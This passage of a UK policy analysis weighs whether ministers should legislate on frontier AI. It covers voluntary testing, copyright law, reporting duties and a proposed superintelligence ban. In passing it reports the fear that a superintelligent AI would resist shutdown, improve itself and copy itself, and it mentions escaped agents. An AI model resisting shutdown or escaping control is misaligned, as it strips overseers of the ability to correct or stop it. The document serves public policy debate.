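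Companies can have selfish reasons to ask for rules, such as raising costs for smaller rivals. But it is hard for ministers to stay confident in voluntary measures when some of the companies taking part in them are not confident that they work.

The arrangement also doesn't cover every developer. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that Chinese companies are producing more open-weight models, which are cheap, easy to adopt and hard to control after release. AISI's good relations with three companies offer little protection against developers that have made no agreement. This condition is the most clearly met of the five.

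### Do existing legal powers cover the risks?

DSIT already conceded much of this point in 2024, when it described how frontier developers fall between regulators' remits. Two parliamentary committees have since reached similar conclusions. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) lists uncertain legal liability, lack of transparency and a fragmented regulatory landscape among the problems with existing protections.

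The human rights committee made 20 recommendations, including a due diligence duty on both AI developers and the organisations that use their systems (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*). It also wanted an oversight body "with teeth" (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). The government's reply in November stressed existing specialist regulators, the approach DSIT had found inadequate for general-purpose models.

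The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gives ministers one new power, to make regulations on AI safety, particularly on illegal AI-generated content, but Rough found that they had not used it by October. Such regulations could probably deal with a tool that produces abusive images. It is much less likely that they could require a developer to hand over a model for testing or report an escaped agent.

Narayan has made a bolder claim about existing law, which is that it already prevents anyone from building superintelligence in the UK.

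### Does copyright law ban superintelligence?

At the Labour Party conference in autumn 2026, Narayan said that the UK had in effect already banned superintelligence. According to Breese, his reasons were that the country lacks the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law makes it "currently illegal to develop a frontier large language model based on the transformer architecture". (Transformers are the type of neural network behind most leading language models.) He therefore saw no need to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

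Developers train these models on enormous amounts of text, much of it under copyright. If they copy it in the UK without permission, they may infringe the owners' rights. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, told Tech Policy Press that Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". He said the minister was, in practice, describing how difficult and expensive it is to license such large datasets.

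Copyright is a poor substitute for a ban in several ways:

- **Permission makes training lawful.** A developer can buy licences or use its own material. The richest companies, which are the likeliest to build superintelligence, can best afford to.
- **The state does not usually enforce it.** Infringement of this kind is unlikely to be a crime. The owners of the copied works have to sue, and they may prefer a payment to a court order.
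- **It does not reach training abroad.** Getty Images sued Stability AI partly for copying its photographs to train an image generator. By the time of the trial Getty accepted that there was no evidence of training in the UK, and it dropped that part of the case. Gregor Schmid of the law firm Taylor Wessing considers this the closest the British courts have come to testing the question.
- **It is indifferent to danger.** A harmless model trained on pirated novels could infringe copyright, while a dangerous one trained on licensed text would not.

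Parliament could also remove the obstacle by accident. AI companies have long wanted easier access to copyrighted works, and changing the law to give them that access would lift Narayan's supposed ban on superintelligence without any debate about superintelligence.

The shortage of data centres and energy is a practical obstacle, not a legal one, and Sunak's government had already committed money to public supercomputers, as DSIT noted in 2024. Narayan is probably right that nobody is about to train the world's most advanced model in Britain, but that does not apply to models that people build elsewhere and use in the UK. The condition on existing powers therefore looks met, despite the copyright claim.

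### Has anyone identified targeted rules?

In early 2024 DSIT was still asking which duties to impose. Ministers can now draw on laws in force in the EU, California and South Korea, and a British bill could include a clause for each of the committee's ten gaps. Incident reporting and compulsory access for AISI are both targeted in DSIT's sense, because they could apply to a handful of companies and deal with problems that have already arisen.

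Other proposals are much broader than a law on a few frontier developers. The human rights committee's recommendations would regulate the whole AI supply chain and ban systems that infer people's emotions. There may be good reasons for this breadth, but it also helps to explain why ministers have struggled to agree on the scope of a bill. Breese describes legislators as caught between preventing a future catastrophe and dealing with harm that AI is already doing, such as its effects on mental health.

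The power to stop a release is the hardest to draft. An official would need to know how dangerous a model must be before the power applies, and the first gap the committee identified is that the UK has no such definition. Countries at the Seoul summit promised to work on shared thresholds but had produced none by the next summit. A bill could leave the decision to a regulator's judgement, with a right of appeal, but companies would then find it hard to plan. So ministers have suitable proposals for access and reporting, but not yet a complete one for stopping a release.

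### Would a law reduce risk without holding back innovation?

The government's strongest argument for holding back is that UK law has limited reach. The committee accepts that most leading developers have their headquarters in the United States and China, outside the UK's jurisdiction. A British authority could stop a company selling a model in the UK, but the company could still release it elsewhere or use it in its own laboratories. If the weights were public, anyone in the UK could probably download them. In October, Narayan said open distribution made it "impossible to be an isolated island". He also argued that Britain needs scientific and technical expertise as well as new laws.

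California's experience partly supports DSIT's worry that an early law would become outdated, because the state's reporting rules did not cover the Hugging Face hack seven months after they took effect. A British law written in 2024 might well have used a compute threshold that misses many of today's leading models.

Companies might also respond to a law by sharing less with AISI. They now cooperate partly because the institute is useful to them, and they might give a regulator only what the law required.

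Each of these objections is stronger against some kinds of law than others. The companies' foreign headquarters limit what a ban on release could achieve, but the UK can attach duties to selling a product in its market, as the EU does. These companies already prepare risk assessments and incident reports for other governments, so giving copies to AISI would take little extra work. The benefit would also be modest, since information does not stop an accident, though it could help prevent the next one. To keep the law from becoming outdated, Parliament could pass a general duty and let ministers update the details. The committee itself thinks regulation will have to become more flexible.

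When DSIT published its conditions, the Ada Lovelace Institute warned that legislating only after they had been met risked being "too little, too late". A bill takes months to pass, and a new regulator needs time to hire people. If ministers begin only when they are confident, the law will take effect at least a year or so after the problem appears.

The committee also disputes that safety rules would necessarily slow growth. It argues that people and businesses will not adopt AI unless they trust it, and that recent incidents have damaged that trust. It also sees a potential export industry in AI assurance, in which British firms would check systems for customers around the world. The argument about trust is plausible but hard to test, because people often adopt technology they say they distrust. A duty to report incidents might reduce trust at first by making more failures public.

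The condition is probably met for access and reporting requirements, because the burden is low and AISI has already shown that it can use the information. Ministers could still reasonably lack the confidence that DSIT's test requires for a power to halt releases.

### The bill to prohibit superintelligence

Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who chairs the human rights committee, wants to go much further. On 8 September 2026 he introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Bill, which would prohibit "the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence systems" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). He used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbench MP make a short speech arguing for a new law. Such bills rarely pass without the government's support.

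Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers from several parties, including 15 former ministers, signed a letter asking Burnham to back the bill and seek an international agreement through the G20. The campaign group ControlAI published the letter. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. MPs were due to debate the bill again on 13 November. Burnham set out his own plans on 30 November, and they did not include a ban.

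Sobel gave his reasons in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*. He believes nobody could control a superintelligent system built with anything like today's methods, because it would resist shutdown, improve itself and copy itself. He therefore thinks it would threaten the country that built it as much as any other. He cites Geoffrey Irving, until recently AISI's chief scientific officer, who has said the best plan is not to build superintelligent AI yet. Sobel admits that a British ban might not by itself produce an international agreement, but thinks it would force the government to confront the danger.

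Des Browne, a former defence secretary, makes a similar case in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a commentary for the defence think tank RUSI. He compares superintelligence with nuclear weapons. Before the first nuclear test, some scientists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that this was extraordinarily unlikely and went ahead. Browne argues that AI developers have no equivalent calculation, and that many leading scientists say the risk is real. He also thinks that a ban is in every state's interest, because no state gains from a technology that nobody can control.

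Browne's argument is strong if superintelligence is possible and uncontrollable, but experts dispute both. Rough calls superintelligence hypothetical and says there is still debate about whether anyone could build it. AISI's directors, who are more worried than most officials, still called themselves highly uncertain. A government would also not see the common interest that Browne sees if it thought its own scientists could control such a system, or if it expected a rival to build one anyway.

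A ban also needs to define what it prohibits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that a comparable American bill would ban AI with traits that its sponsors say existing AI already has. Sobel's bill has the same problem if it relies on similar traits. A broad definition would cover useful products, while a narrow one might apply only after somebody has built the thing the law is meant to prevent. Legislators could avoid part of the problem by banning an observable practice, such as letting AI systems develop their successors without human approval. Enforcing this would require inspectors inside the companies, because the work happens before release.

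Enforcement would be difficult as well. If Narayan is right that the UK lacks the means to build superintelligence, a domestic ban would mostly prohibit work that nobody there is about to do. A ban on "development" might still cover research at Google DeepMind's London headquarters, but companies could move that research abroad, and the UK would then lose the researchers and some of its influence.

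Sobel has suggested a more practical step, an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that he wants the House of Lords to take up. It would create a "kill switch", a power to shut down dangerous AI that threatens critical infrastructure. PoliticsHome quotes no definition of superintelligence for this power, and the power may not need one, since officials could judge a system by what it was doing. It would work best on systems running in British data centres. It could not reach an agent on overseas servers, except to the extent that UK networks could block it.

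### Which disagreements can evidence settle?

Some of the dispute is about facts. Ministers and MPs could find out whether voluntary measures are failing by publishing, for each major model, when AISI received it, whether it was the final version and how long the tests lasted. They could also ask whether companies report incidents to AISI as quickly as the EU's Code requires. They will find it harder to establish in advance whether a law would damage AISI's access, but the EU's experience since August 2026 will provide some evidence. If companies continue to cooperate with European officials who can fine them, Narayan's worry will look weaker.

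Other disagreements would remain even if everyone knew all the facts. Suppose two ministers agree that a law would cost the economy £1 billion a year and reduce the annual chance of a disaster by one in a thousand. For comparison, the committee cites estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to the UK's output over the next decade. In purely financial terms, the law would break even if the disaster cost £1 trillion, about a third of the UK's annual output. One minister might think avoiding a disaster involving mass deaths is obviously worth more than that. The other might prefer to spend the £1 billion on hospitals, where the benefit is certain.

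According to UK Parliament's record of his evidence to a committee, the minister, Narayan, complained that people too often treat innovation and safety as a trade-off. He is right about some measures. Better security protects a company's secrets as well as the public, and customers like products that work as intended. But testing a model for three more months delays its release by that long, and a minister has to decide whether the delay is worth it.

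The most basic disagreement is over who bears the burden of proof. Under DSIT's test, the government does not legislate until it is confident that a law would work. Browne would put the burden on developers. He joined more than 800 public figures in calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until the public consents and scientists agree that developers can build it safely. Byrne's position is closer to Browne's on this point. When his Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened its inquiry, he said that "we cannot allow AI companies freedom to unleash dangers they cannot control", although the committee has not endorsed a ban.
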